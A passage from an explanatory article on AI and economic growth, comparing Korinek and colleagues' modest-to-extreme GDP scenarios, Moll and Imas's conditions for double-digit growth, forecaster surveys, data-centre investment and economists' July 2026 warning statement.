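| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the latest year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The method starts much like Acemoglu's. In the substantial scenario, labour receives 60 percent of income, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, people use it 40 percent of the time, and the gain is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or 57 percent. Multiplying the four gives a productivity gain of about 3 percent. GDP rises by more, 8.3 percent, largely because firms add machines and data centres to do the automated work. The same multiplication for the modest scenario gives a gain of 0.7 percent in a few years, which Acemoglu estimates would take a decade.

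Growth in the extreme scenario averages about 10 percent a year from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, and 15.4 percent in the final year. That would be unprecedented for a rich country, but growth has to last longer to count as epochal. In the model, AI can do only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, which accounts for about 37 percent of all spending. Under the simple weak-link formula, making all that work free would multiply output by only 1.6. Extra investment and workers changing jobs would raise that limit, but 15 percent annual growth could hardly continue for decades unless robots took over physical work too. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave robots out.

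The fast growth in the extreme scenario comes almost entirely from AI taking over existing work, not from new ideas. Even in that scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, because discoveries take decades to accumulate and research still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues call this figure surprising and probably too low, since their model leaves out some of the ways AI could speed up its own improvement.

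Investment has a larger effect. In the main version of the extreme scenario, the stock of machines, buildings and data centres ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. The gain in GDP is 32 percent in that version, 21 percent if investors respond much less to higher returns, and 43 percent if they supply unlimited capital at today's rate of return.

Almost all the extra income in the extreme scenario goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher than without AI. Workers' total income is only 0.5 percent higher. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower and unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9 percent, while wages in other occupations are about a third higher. Keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP. The model does not include limits on automation, which voters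 might well demand in response to changes this large.

Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's likely abilities, use and effects, and put the answers into the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. About 10 percent of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* These figures reflect public expectations, and most respondents have no special knowledge of how firms will use AI.

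### What double-digit growth would need

Moll and Imas agree that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. They show that a textbook model can produce it with innocent-looking numbers. But they argue that it will happen within 10 to 15 years only if five assumptions all hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
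3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

The need for continued spending is the least obvious of these. GDP growth is roughly the average growth of different industries, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose the output that AI automates doubles every year while everything else grows by 2 percent. If people spend 5 percent of their money on the automated output, the economy grows by 6.9 percent. If falling prices cut that share to 1 percent, the economy grows by only 3 percent, even though the automated output still doubles every year.

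Moll and Imas expect spending to move towards messy jobs that are hard to automate, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because a person provides them. Live music and counselling are likely examples of relational goods. As people get richer, they may spend more on all three and bid up their prices. This argument is strong for the next 10 to 15 years but weaker over a longer period, because better robots could take on messy jobs, and tastes could change if automated versions of relational goods became much better.

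Their concern about demand is more debatable. Unlike new workers, copies of an AI model don't buy anything for themselves. If the extra income goes to a few owners who neither spend nor invest it, firms will have little reason to expand. But owners who expect high returns are likely to invest in more machines, as they do in the extreme scenario, and that also creates demand. Governments could also tax some of the income and give it to people who would spend it.

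Cyber attacks could cause great harm, but they would slow growth only if the damage kept increasing. To cut annual growth from 12 to 10 percent, the damage would have to increase by about 2 percent of GDP every year. A steady level of damage would lower output once but not slow growth after that. A single disaster might have a larger effect by making companies and regulators afraid to use AI.

Moll and Imas are probably too strict in requiring explosive technological progress. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent in one year with hardly any contribution from new ideas. Rapid automation can be enough for a few years if firms invest heavily. The requirement is much more reasonable for epochal growth, because the economy would need new inventions to keep growing that fast for decades after machines had taken over the tasks that were ready to automate.

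Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of Moll's bet that no year through 2033 will bring growth of 15 percent. The rise must be above the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. Moll and Andrew Ho have put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At those odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. MacAskill's side could therefore think such growth unlikely and still expect to make money, so the bet doesn't show that they expect it to happen.

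### Forecasters, investors and economists in AI companies

Most people surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected AI to have a small effect on growth. Academic economists, AI companies' employees, policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy and the public all gave a median forecast of 2.5 percent a year. Official and private baseline forecasts were typically 2.0 percent for the medium term and 1.7 percent for the long term. Some chief executives of AI companies talk about growth of 10 or 15 percent, much more than their employees typically expected.

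The survey also asked about a scenario of rapid AI progress. In it, by 2030, AI outperforms every software engineer and acts at the level of a highly competent chief executive, and robots can do all the tasks in a factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. If it happened, they expected annual growth of 3.5 percent by 2050 and about ten million fewer jobs. The wider group of experts expected growth of around 4 percent.

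Those growth forecasts are hard to reconcile with machines this capable. Annual growth of 3.5 percent instead of 2.4 percent from 2026 to 2050 would make the economy about 29 percent larger. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI could produce that gain by making less than a quarter of tasks free, so weak links alone cannot fully explain the forecasts at that elasticity. The economists must expect slow adoption, political limits or even stronger bottlenecks, unless they stayed close to historical growth rates because those were familiar. They also answered between October 2025 and February 2026 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026), before most of the advances of 2026.

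Debate has done little to bring the sides together, as Asterisk's August 2026 article on technologists and economists points out. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and skilled forecasters spent months discussing long-term risks and trying to persuade one another, but their forecasts barely converged. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3 percent among the AI specialists and 0.4 percent among the skilled forecasters. A follow-up in 2023 brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' had stayed at about 0.1 percent.

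Both exercises were mainly about catastrophe, so they are only indirect evidence about the dispute over growth. But they make it less likely that the dispute is a misunderstanding that good discussion would resolve. Neither side in the tournament foresaw how fast AI would improve. The specialists gave an 8.6 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the skilled forecasters gave 2.3 percent. These underestimates are a reason to doubt cautious forecasts of capabilities, but they don't show that cautious forecasts of growth are wrong.

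Investors' behaviour suggests larger effects than the surveys do. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a paper that works backwards from technology companies' spending to the growth that would justify it. The five largest data-centre companies invested about $380 billion in 2025, and the paper projects $1.09 trillion for 2027. It estimates that this spending makes sense if GDP is between 5 and 58 percentage points higher by 2030. That range runs from below Anthropic's substantial scenario to well above its extreme one. Companies have a strong reason to judge these investments carefully, but they may also be spending to keep up with competitors, and investors have overbuilt railways and telephone networks before.

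Economists have nevertheless become more worried about being unprepared. On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement, "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories warn that AI could become "radically more powerful" within a decade and bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", as The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* reports. Korinek told Lichtenberg (2026) that "we are driving in the fog". The statement doesn't forecast a growth rate, so someone who expects 2.5 percent growth but sees a small chance of much faster growth could sign it.

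Some signatories work for AI companies, including the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Silicon Canals notes that they signed as individuals and that their employers did not endorse the statement. Several economists who produced the main research on AI and growth have also taken jobs in the industry. Jones is on leave from Stanford to work at the Anthropic Institute, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that Korinek has also joined Anthropic and that Imas has joined Google.

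These economists' employers benefit when investors expect AI to transform the economy, which is a reason to check the economists' assumptions. But their conclusions don't always promote AI. Imas argues against expecting double-digit growth, and Jones is the best-known advocate of weak links. Their jobs give them access to data on how customers use AI, which could help answer some open questions about adoption. The policy researcher Molly Kinder expects them to push for more of that data to become public, but worries that they may no longer be free to say what they think.
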